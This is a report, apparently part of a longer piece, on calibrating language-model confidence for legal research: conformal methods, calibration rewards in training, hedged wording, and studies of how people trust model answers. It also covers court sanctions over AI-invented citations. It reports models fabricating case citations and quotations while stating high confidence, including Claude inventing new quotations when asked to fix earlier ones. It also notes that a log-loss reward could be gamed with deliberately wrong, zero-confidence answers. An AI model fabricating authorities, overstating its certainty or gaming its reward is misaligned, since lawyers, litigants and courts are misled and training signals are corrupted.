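Suppose an answer about a case gives the court (score 5), the year (4), the author (3) and a page number (0), and only the author is wrong. To remove the author, the cutoff for this answer has to be just above 3, which keeps the court and the year but also removes the correct page number.

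The guarantee comes from the ranking in step 5. If the new question resembles the 50 marked ones, the cutoff it needs is equally likely to fall in any of 51 positions. The chance that it is no higher than the 41st is therefore at least 41/51, or 80.4%. In general, for n marked answers and a permitted failure rate α, the chosen position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and

Pr(every remaining claim is correct) ≥ 1 − α

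A claim is correct here if the reference source supports it. The examples must be exchangeable, meaning that any ordering of the marked questions and the new one is equally likely. With 50 marked answers, the method can guarantee at most about 98%, and a 99% guarantee requires at least 99 marked answers.

The probability is an average over possible sets of marked answers as well as over new questions, so 80% isn't guaranteed for a particular answer, a particular topic or the one set of answers that a developer marked. Mohri and Hashimoto split their data in half at random 1,000 times, setting the cutoff on one half and testing it on the other. The results closely matched the targets on average but had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, partly because each test half had only 25 answers.

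An empty answer also satisfies the guarantee, so the number of claims that remain matters. On short biographies, the share of answers with no unsupported claims rose from roughly 25% to 80%, and about half of the claims remained. On questions from Google searches, the share rose by about 15 points after removing a quarter of the claims. On math problems, a similar improvement required removing about a tenth of the claims.

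Errors that a model repeats across samples would make this method less useful. If more than 20% of the marked answers contained a false claim that appeared in all five extra samples, an 80% target would raise the cutoff to the top of the scale, and little would remain of any answer. GPT-4's tendency to state that litigation ended with the Supreme Court's decision could produce such errors.

Removing claims can also change the meaning of a legal answer. If an answer contains the claims that an employer may dismiss a worker without notice and that this applies only to misconduct, deleting the second claim leaves a misleading rule. Mohri and Hashimoto assume that an answer is correct if every remaining claim is correct, which isn't always true when a rule has exceptions.

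### Whether legal questions meet the conditions

Legal questions meet these conditions only in a narrow setting. A vendor could draw a random sample of last month's questions, have lawyers mark the answers, and reasonably expect next month's questions to be similar. But a new decision can make previously correct answers wrong even if the questions stay the same. Users may also ask different questions once they learn what the tool does well.

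The average can also hide differences between courts, as it can with a single recalibration rule. If a tool receives equal numbers of Supreme Court and district court questions, it could meet an 80% accuracy guarantee by answering 95% of the Supreme Court questions correctly and 65% of the district court questions.

Faria and colleagues applied a related method, conformal risk control, to their trust scores for claims about Bangladesh's labor statute. They chose the lowest threshold τ for which

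(n / (n + 1)) × R(τ) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ 0.10

where n is the number of marked examples and R(τ) is the false-accept rate among them. The extra term allows for small samples. With 50 examples, for instance, the measured rate has to be 8.2% or lower. If no threshold qualifies, the system rejects every claim.

The false-accept rate of 8.1% was within the 10% target, and the system still released at least one claim for 97% or more of the questions in every category. This is encouraging, but the researchers wrote all 500 questions from one statute. Faria and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed, without verifying, that the marked examples represent the questions real users would ask.

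### Rewarding accurate confidence in training

Thresholds and cutoffs work with whatever scores the model produces. Training can improve the scores themselves. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model reason about a question, answer it, assess its uncertainty and state a confidence q. Its reward was

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier penalty. A right answer at a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong one at 0.9 earns −0.81. A wrong answer at 0.1 earns only −0.01.

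If an answer has a true chance p of being right, the expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², as shown earlier. The expected reward is therefore

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the expected reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. Its expected reward is then p², which grows with p, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.36 at a stated confidence of 0.6 and about 0.24 at 0.95.

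Log loss, though also a proper scoring rule, would not work in place of the Brier penalty. With log loss, a model that had a 50% chance of being right and stated 50% confidence would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. It could raise its reward to 0 by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, removing some of the passages needed to answer them so that the model would face real uncertainty. They compared it with a version rewarded only for right answers. They also trained a second 7-billion-parameter model to predict which of that version's answers were right, a more powerful post-hoc correction than Platt scaling. The last two columns show averages over six question sets that the models had not trained on.

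| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a second model scoring the answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward with the Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The Brier penalty barely reduced accuracy, but much of the improvement in calibration did not require it. The Brier score on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 with the ordinary reward to 0.21 with the penalty, while giving every answer a confidence of 0.62 would have scored about 0.24. The penalty's main advantage is better ranking. With the ordinary reward, confidence scores were no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, and recalibration couldn't have fixed that.

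The advantage was smaller on math. After training on math problems, the model with the new reward and the second model both had an ECE of 0.10, but the second model ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67. On unfamiliar question sets, the ECE was 0.21 or more, which Damani and colleagues acknowledge is still high.

### The same reward from risk thresholds

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, reached the same formula in a different way. They started from the grading scheme with penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed, and put a randomly chosen confidence threshold t in each training prompt. This failed because the model's refusals hardly changed with the threshold, and it declined to answer too often even when the threshold was zero.

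They then asked the model for a confidence score p and had software withhold the answer if p was below a threshold t. They set the reward at 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for a withheld one, and averaged the reward over all values of t from 0 to 1. On average, a right answer earns 2p − p² and a wrong one −p², the same as in Damani and colleagues' formula.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on math problems. They tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard math problems, and on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions unlike its training data. The ECE in the table is a smoothed version.

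| Model | Math accuracy | Math ECE | Math AUROC | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA ECE | SimpleQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 29.1% | 0.632 | 0.715 | 6.2% | 0.821 | 0.561 |
| Qwen3-4B after training | 39.5% | 0.177 | 0.902 | 5.8% | 0.459 | 0.704 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | 0.431 | 0.699 | 54.5% | 0.451 | 0.556 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.160 | 0.706 | 43.8% | 0.098 | 0.838 |

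On math, the trained model ranked its answers much better than GPT-5 did. Wu and colleagues also measured how much the ratio of right to wrong answers improved when the software withheld answers. Averaged over all thresholds, the gain on a log scale was 0.802 for the trained model and 0.207 for GPT-5. But each model's gain is relative to its own starting point, and GPT-5 still solved far more problems.

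Wu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a skill that transfers to new subjects independently of factual knowledge. The SimpleQA results support this only in part. The model got better at ranking its answers by confidence, but its average confidence must have been roughly 0.4 to 0.5 on questions it answered correctly only 5.8% of the time. Its ECE was similar to Gemini 2.5 Pro's because both were badly calibrated. This suggests that training on math would not be enough to calibrate a legal tool.

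### Training a RAG model to decline

*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang et al., October 2026) applied a similar reward to models that answer from retrieved passages. The confidence score is the average token probability, and the model can reply "I don't know." A right answer scores up to 1, and a wrong one scores between −1 and −1.5, with larger penalties for higher confidence.

The reward for declining a question depends on how the model does in its other attempts at the same question. If one attempt is right and five are wrong, there is a 94% probability that the model's true accuracy on the question is below one half, and the reward for declining is 0.44. If five are right and one is wrong, the reward is −0.44, which discourages the model from declining questions it can answer.

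Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 questions and gave them five Wikipedia passages per question. TruthRL, one of the comparison methods, gives a reward of 1 for right answers, 0 for refusals and −1 for wrong answers. The table gives the outcomes for Llama, calculated from the published measures.

| Questions | Method | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
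| Natural Questions | Prompt only | 27.5% | 36.6% | 36.0% |
| Natural Questions | TruthRL | 33.7% | 19.4% | 46.9% |
| Natural Questions | CalibraRL | 26.5% | 12.1% | 61.4% |
| TriviaQA | Prompt only | 51.1% | 23.8% | 25.1% |
| TriviaQA | TruthRL | 68.3% | 18.9% | 12.8% |
| TriviaQA | CalibraRL | 60.9% | 15.0% | 24.1% |
| HotpotQA | Prompt only | 20.0% | 31.6% | 48.4% |
| HotpotQA | TruthRL | 24.5% | 22.7% | 52.8% |
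| HotpotQA | CalibraRL | 20.7% | 15.5% | 63.8% |

On Natural Questions, CalibraRL removed two-thirds of the wrong answers that Llama gave with a prompt alone and lost almost no right ones. Its advantage over TruthRL is less clear, because its rate of wrong answers was about seven points lower but so was its rate of right ones. A lawyer who fears a false answer more than a missing one would prefer CalibraRL.

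ECE fell by an average of 30.8% across both models and all three question sets, but it still ranged from 0.13 to 0.35. Zhang and colleagues measured it only on the questions each model answered, so declining more hard questions would lower it even if the confidence scores stayed the same. On Natural Questions, Llama's accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 43% to 69%. If all of its calibration error was overconfidence, its average confidence also rose, from about 0.75 to 0.88. As with NOVA's fine-tuning, the scores would still need recalibration before a user could read them as probabilities.

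### Putting the score into words

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, keep the model and change the wording of its answers. In May 2026 they described a method that works in four steps:

1. They collect hedging expressions, such as "probably," and have three small language models rate how confident a statement sounds with each one. The ratings give each expression an average and a spread.
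2. For a new answer, the software estimates confidence, for example from how many of 20 sampled replies have the same meaning.
3. Platt scaling corrects that estimate.
4. The software finds the five expressions whose ratings best match the corrected score, and a language model rewrites the answer with them.

Yeh and colleagues tested the method on five models with MMLU, TruthfulQA and SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension set. They fitted the Platt rule on 30% of each set and tested on the rest. The three small models then rated how confident the rewritten answers sounded, and the researchers compared the ratings with accuracy. When sampling agreement was the score, a version of the ECE fell by 50% on MMLU, 59% on SQuAD and 45% on TruthfulQA. The method also outperformed a prompt that told the model to hedge.

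A rule fitted on one question set still reduced calibration error on the others, by 30% to 62%. In some cases it worked better than a rule fitted on the set being tested. Yeh and colleagues explain that a rule can transfer when the models err in the same direction on both sets. This result doesn't contradict Shen's finding about thresholds, because an adjustment in the right direction can reduce calibration error without keeping the error rate below a fixed maximum.

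The evaluation had no human readers. The three models that rated the rewritten answers had also rated the hedging expressions, so the test partly measures the method against its own scale. Yeh and colleagues checked the models' ratings against an existing set of human ratings, but lawyers may read hedges differently. "The court would probably allow the claim" could mean that the law is unsettled, or that the law is settled but the tool has low confidence in its answer, and a lawyer would respond differently to each.

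### How the methods compare

The table compares these methods with ordinary post-hoc recalibration.

| Method | Access to the model | Labeled data | Added cost | Effect on ranking | New kinds of question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platt or temperature scaling | Confidence scores | Marked answers, often hundreds or more | Almost none after fitting | None | May need a new rule |
| Certified deferral | Confidence scores | 200 marked answers per question set in Shen's test | Almost none, apart from people handling deferred questions | None | The certificate no longer holds |
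| Conformal factuality | Answers only | 50 answers per question set, with every claim marked | Five more samples, plus splitting, scoring and rewriting | None | The guarantee no longer holds |
| Training with a calibration reward | Full control of the model | 10,000 to 20,000 questions with known answers | A training run, and sometimes longer answers | Can improve it | Often better than ordinary training, but still poorly calibrated |
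| Rewriting with hedges | Answers only | 30% of each question set | 20 samples and a rewrite | Little, because it follows the original score | Calibration improved in every test, by varying amounts |

A law firm that uses a closed model could apply any of these methods except training, if it paid to have answers marked and the vendor allowed repeated queries. Training is the only method that can make the model's own confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and only a vendor or someone with an open model can do it. A vendor could combine the methods by training the model, then recalibrating its scores and setting a threshold.

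Faria and colleagues' 500 questions on Bangladeshi labor law are the only dedicated legal test among these studies. TruthfulQA includes a few questions about law, and Shen describes one, about domestic violence. Qwen2.5-14B's stated confidence was 0.90, and Platt scaling lowered it to 0.696, below the threshold of 0.702, so the system deferred. Deferring was right because the model's answer was wrong, but a single question can't show how well the method works in law. The training methods used general knowledge and math questions, which have short answers that software can check. To train a model on legal research in the same way, a developer would need thousands of legal questions with answers as easy to check, or would have to pay lawyers to grade the model's answers.

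## What overconfident answers do to lawyers, litigants and courts

An overconfident answer does harm when someone believes it and acts on it. In experiments, people who read a model's answers could barely tell the right ones from the wrong ones, and they trusted longer answers more. Court records show what can happen when lawyers file such answers without checking them, but rarely whether the lawyer trusted the tool or ran out of time.

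### How people judge a model's answers

Users rarely see a confidence score, so they have to judge an answer by how it reads. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well 301 people in the United States could do this. Each participant saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered short trivia questions. The researchers also calculated each model's own confidence from its token probabilities.

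| Measure | Model | Token probabilities | People, default explanations | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| ECE | PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| ECE | GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| AUROC | GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| AUROC | PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| AUROC | GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With the default explanations, participants were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' token probabilities separated the two much better, so the models had useful information that their explanations did not convey.

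Steyvers and colleagues also conclude that people consistently overestimate the models. Part of that result comes from the choice of questions, because the researchers deliberately included many on which the models were unsure. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the selected questions right, compared with 85% of a broader sample, so a participant who expected its usual accuracy would have overestimated it by 22 percentage points. The choice of questions is less likely to explain the poor ranking, because AUROC doesn't depend on the share of wrong answers.

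In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Each began with "I am not sure," "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure." Some were long (a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5), some were short (34 words), and some gave only the answer and the expression of certainty. Participants trusted an answer more when it sounded more certain, and also when it was longer. The extra length did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones, as their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Long legal answers may therefore be riskier than short ones, because they contain more statements that could be wrong and readers find them more convincing.

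The last column of the table gives the results when the wording matched the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, the researchers counted only estimates for answers that said "not sure" when the token probability was 0.65 or lower, "sure" when it was above 0.75, and "somewhat sure" in between. They chose these cutoffs using the same data, which makes the result look better than it would on new questions. When they averaged over all the cutoffs they tried, a little more than half of the improvement remained.

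Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped participants see which answers to doubt, but it did not make their own choices more accurate, because they didn't know enough to replace those answers. On the exam questions, participants chose an answer after seeing the model's, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

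Hedges can improve decisions when people are able to look things up. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions each and let them use any source. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. Half the answers shown to one group had a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems," and half of those shown to another had an impersonal one, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems." First-person hedges made people less confident in the system, less likely to agree with it and more often correct. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

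The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. Rejecting answers at random would not have improved accuracy either, because the system was right half the time and each question had only two options. Participants who saw first-person hedges must have relied more on other sources or their own knowledge. A hedge can therefore help by reminding people to check an answer, but only if they are able to check it.

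The exact wording also affects how much people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 52% of the time when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% of the time when it began "I'm pretty confident it's," although the two phrases mean nearly the same thing. A vendor that expresses confidence scores in words would have to test the phrases on its own users.

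Showing people the sources does not solve the problem. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true using retrieved passages, AI explanations or both. Their average confidence was above 0.6 even when they were wrong. They were more confident with retrieved passages than with explanations alone, whether they were right or wrong. A legal tool that links its answers to cases could have a similar effect.

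### An audit of confident legal errors

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, August 2026) tested three consumer tools on Indian contract law: ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2), the free version of Perplexity, which searches the web, and Meta AI inside WhatsApp. The 60 test disputes were adapted from known cases or built on statutes, without identifying names, dates or places. Fifty covered established law. The other ten focused on the 2018 amendments to the Specific Relief Act, which made it easier to get a court to order someone to carry out a contract.

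Each tool was prompted to act as a senior jurist equivalent to a justice of India's Supreme Court and give a definitive verdict, the legal authority for it and a confidence score from 1 to 10. In one case, a seller breaks a contract, and the buyer immediately hires someone else to complete the transaction and sues for the cost. The buyer can't recover it, because the amended Act requires at least 30 days' written notice. Perplexity invented a seven-day notice period.

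John and colleagues report a "high-confidence error rate," the share of all 60 cases that a tool got wrong with a confidence of 9 or 10. The last column of the table gives a range calculated from their published results.

| Tool | Right | Wrong | Wrong at 9 or 10 | High-confidence error rate | Accuracy of answers at 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 53 | 7 | 4 | 6.7% | 90–93% |
| Perplexity | 46 | 14 | 9 | 15.0% | 61–84% |
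| Meta AI | 41 | 19 | 19 | 31.7% | 41–68% |

John and colleagues caution that the high-confidence error rate does not measure calibration. A perfectly calibrated tool that was right 90% of the time and always gave a confidence of 9 would have a rate of 10%, which is worse than ChatGPT's. They also note that the prompt may have raised the scores by asking for the definitive verdict of a top judge.

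The last column comes closer to measuring calibration. ChatGPT's average confidence was 9.4. If that average covers all 60 cases and the scores were whole numbers, at most 19 answers could have scored 8 or lower, so at least 41 must have scored 9 or 10. Only four of those were wrong, so ChatGPT's high scores were about right if a 9 means 90%. Meta AI's were far too high. All of its wrong answers scored 9 or 10, so a user could not have spotted any of them by looking for lower scores.

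John and colleagues suggest that the tools rely too heavily on the many judgments that predate the 2018 amendments, but the evidence for this is thin. ChatGPT, Perplexity and Meta AI answered seven, six and five of the ten amendment cases correctly, and did only one case better on damages and contract terms, where the law is established. The researchers acknowledge that they could not inspect the tools' workings to confirm the cause. In one amendment case, the correct answer was that the law is unsettled, which is hard to reconcile with a prompt that demands a definitive verdict.

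John and colleagues surveyed 380 Indian law students about their experience and habits. The paper's title also asks whether students know when legal AI is wrong, but the researchers did not test this by giving them answers to judge. About 79% said they had come across an invented citation. Those who had done so several times rated how often they checked AI answers at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. The researchers suggest that bad experiences may make students more careful. But students who rarely check would also rarely discover that a citation was fake, and the survey can't distinguish between the two explanations. Most students (82%) knew that filing invented cases could put them in contempt of court, but 71% had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI.

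### A lawyer who replaced reading with AI checks

In February 2026, Katherine Polk Failla, a federal judge in New York, entered judgment against a company because its lawyer kept filing false citations. In the case, *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v Affable Avenue LLC*, the toy company Flycatcher had sued Affable Avenue and other sellers over its trademarks. Affable's lawyer, Steven Feldman, filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the suit. The brief cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist, and attributed quotations to real cases that did not contain them. Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, noticed the errors and asked Feldman to withdraw the brief. When Feldman didn't, MacMull told the court.

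Feldman said that he had found his cases through Google and then put the brief through three rounds of AI review:

1. He ran some of the arguments through vLex.
2. He ran the brief through Paxton AI to check the citations.
3. He ran it through AI again.

He admitted that he had not fully checked the citations himself. Failla accepted that AI had invented the cases but found the rest of his account incoherent, so the three rounds may not have happened as he described. She added that he would have broken the rules even if his whole account were true, because he had submitted cases without reading them.

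Several automated checks are much better than one only if they miss different errors. If each of three tools missed one fake citation in five, and their mistakes were independent, all three would miss only one in 125. But if all three accept the same fake citations because they look normal, the second and third checks won't catch any that the first missed.

When the court ordered Feldman to explain himself, he quoted an article about *Mata v. Avianca*, an earlier case about invented opinions, and attributed the words to the case itself. He then submitted a reply brief that cited another nonexistent case, even though his own earlier papers had cited the correct one.

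Failla struck Affable's motion papers and entered a default judgment, so Affable lost without a ruling on its defense. She found that Feldman had acted in bad faith because he either knew that the citations were false or avoided finding out. The sanction was severe because he had ignored repeated warnings and given evasive answers, so it doesn't show how a court would punish a single mistake. Affable was penalized for Feldman's conduct because US courts hold parties responsible for what their lawyers do. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) notes that Affable's remedy would presumably be a malpractice suit against Feldman. In October 2026, according to The National Law Review (2026), the court also ordered Feldman to pay $38,877.59 for MacMull's fees and costs.

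### Asking a chatbot to correct its own errors

*Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) quotes Judge Jerry Edwards Jr.'s order in *Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers*, a Louisiana case from May 2026. A lawyer named Wilkins used Anthropic's Claude to write a brief, and a law clerk found invented quotations in the draft. Wilkins told Claude about the errors, asked it to correct them and filed the new version without reviewing it. That version also contained invented quotations, so the clerk's check did not keep them out of the filing.

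The clerk's check worked because a person looked for errors before filing. A chatbot that rewrites a quotation without retrieving the opinion can invent another. Edwards fined Wilkins $1,000 and, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), ordered him to take a three-hour course on using AI in legal practice. Edwards credited his candor but found it hard to understand why Wilkins trusted the second draft when he already knew the first contained inventions.

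Other lawyers have blamed time pressure. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (2026) reports that a lawyer for a former Homeland Security official told a California judge he had used Claude because of "tight time constraints." Government lawyers have made the same mistake. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the court publicly reprimanded a former federal attorney for filing an unverified AI draft with invented quotations. It would ordinarily have punished him more severely, but he had already suffered professional consequences.

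### Why a count of cases is not an error rate

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, keeps a database of court documents that contain AI hallucinations. In June 2026, The Straits Times reported that the database had 1,600 examples from 35 countries, including 1,116 from the United States, 173 from Canada, 74 from Australia and 59 from Britain. The number of such filings had grown eightfold in a year. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit has written that the problem "shows no sign of abating."

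The database can't provide an error rate because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants have prepared with AI. The 1,600 examples would be 16% of 10,000 such filings, but only 0.16% of a million. Rapid growth in the count could mean that the tools have become less reliable, that more people use them, or that judges and opposing lawyers have become better at spotting errors. The count also covers different kinds of problems, from invented cases to plagiarized arguments and outdated advice.

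The true number of affected filings is probably higher than the count. The database relies on contributions from the public, and courts often depend on the other side to find errors, but that safeguard can fail. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi case, the court called in lawyers from both sides over invented citations. The judge fined the four lawyers a total of $8,000 and barred two of them from her district for two years.

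AI errors can also spread when lawyers copy citations from other briefs. The National Law Review's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel's Obligations When AI-Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) describes a lawyer who said he had copied two nonexistent cases from another brief. Opposing counsel did not notice. Even if the original tool had given those citations low confidence scores, the copied text would not have included the scores.

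The database also can't show that overconfidence caused these filings. That would require the tool's confidence scores and evidence that its certainty influenced the user's thinking. Wilkins knew that Claude had already invented quotations, and Feldman kept filing false citations after the court had warned him. Better calibrated scores might not have changed what either of them did.

### What lawyers must check, and in what order

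Lawyers had a duty to check their citations long before chatbots existed. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who files a document certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports its arguments or that there is a serious argument for changing the law. Judge Failla explains that this requires lawyers, at a minimum, to read the authorities they rely on. *Mata v. Avianca* describes the lawyer's role as "gatekeeping." Both courts allow lawyers to use AI.

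A high confidence score can't replace this reading, because a genuine citation may still fail to support the argument, and small risks of a fake one add up over a long brief. If 60 citations each had an independent 99% chance of being genuine, there would be a 45% chance that at least one was fake. For a 95% chance that all 60 were genuine, each would need a probability of about 99.9%. A vendor would need about 3,500 marked citations without an error to certify that level with the statistical bound used for deferral.

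Good confidence scores could help a lawyer decide which citations to check first. Suppose a draft has 60 citations with perfectly calibrated scores, 40 at 0.95 and 20 at 0.6. About ten citations will be wrong, roughly two in the larger group and eight in the smaller one. A lawyer who checked the smaller group first would find most of the errors after a third of the work and could decide early to abandon the draft. But a lawyer who stopped there would still file about two bad citations. Checking in this order also helps only if the scores distinguish well between correct and incorrect citations.

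### Whether checking uses up the time saved

AI can still save time if lawyers read every case, but much less than it first appears. Suppose a lawyer working without AI spends six hours finding 20 cases, ten hours reading them and eight hours writing a brief, for a total of 24 hours. With AI, the lawyer spends four hours on prompts and editing and still spends ten hours reading, for a total of 14. Skipping the reading would increase the saving from ten hours to 20, but half of that would come from neglecting a duty.

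These figures are only an illustration. Bad citations would reduce the saving further. If five of the 20 cases were fake, the lawyer would have to find replacements and might have to rewrite the arguments that depended on them. Earlier research found that law students worked faster with GPT-4, but they did not have to answer to a court for their citations.

Confirming that a case exists is much quicker than reading it. At one minute per citation, Feldman could have looked up all 60 in an hour and found the 14 fakes. Software can do this too if it searches a reliable database. Charlotin is testing an AI tool for finding hallucinations, though he can't guarantee that it won't make mistakes. A lookup won't reveal that a real case says something different from what the lawyer claims, so the lawyer still has to read the cases that exist.

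When a lawyer doesn't check the cases he cites, someone else has to check them. MacMull originally claimed $43,086.59. The court cut his fees by 10%, or $4,209, so they were $42,090 before the reduction, which is about 73 hours at his rate of $575 an hour. Those hours covered both investigating the errors and preparing the fee request. If reading a case takes half an hour, Feldman could have read all 60 in 30 hours. The court reduced the fees largely because Feldman had limited ability to pay, so MacMull's side bore part of the cost.

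### Why people without lawyers face more risk

People without lawyers are less able to tell when an answer is wrong. Much like Steyvers and colleagues' participants, they may learn to doubt an answer without being able to find a better one. Their questions may also contain mistaken assumptions, which GPT-4 often accepted when Dahl and colleagues tested it. The easiest tool to reach may be one of the least reliable. John and colleagues tested Meta AI because it is available to anyone with WhatsApp, and it was the least accurate tool in the Indian audit.

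Checking is also harder without a lawyer. Westlaw and Lexis are expensive, although some law libraries offer free access and Google Scholar has many opinions. After finding a case, the reader must still work out what the court decided, whether the decision binds the local court and whether a later court has overruled it. In a New York State court, a person who apparently had no lawyer cited a real case for the claim that courts excuse unrepresented people who misunderstand local procedure. The judge pointed out that the case involved only companies, which the person could have learned only by reading the opinion, not by confirming that the citation existed.

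People who represent themselves and follow a chatbot's bad advice also have less protection than a lawyer's client. Affable may be able to sue its lawyer, Feldman, for malpractice, but they have no lawyer to sue. Rule 11 also applies to them, so they can face sanctions for false citations.

Many errors that harm people without lawyers will never appear in Charlotin's database, because it covers only documents that reach a court. A tenant who asks a chatbot whether she can fight an eviction may get a confident but wrong "no" and move out without a judge or opposing lawyer ever seeing that answer.
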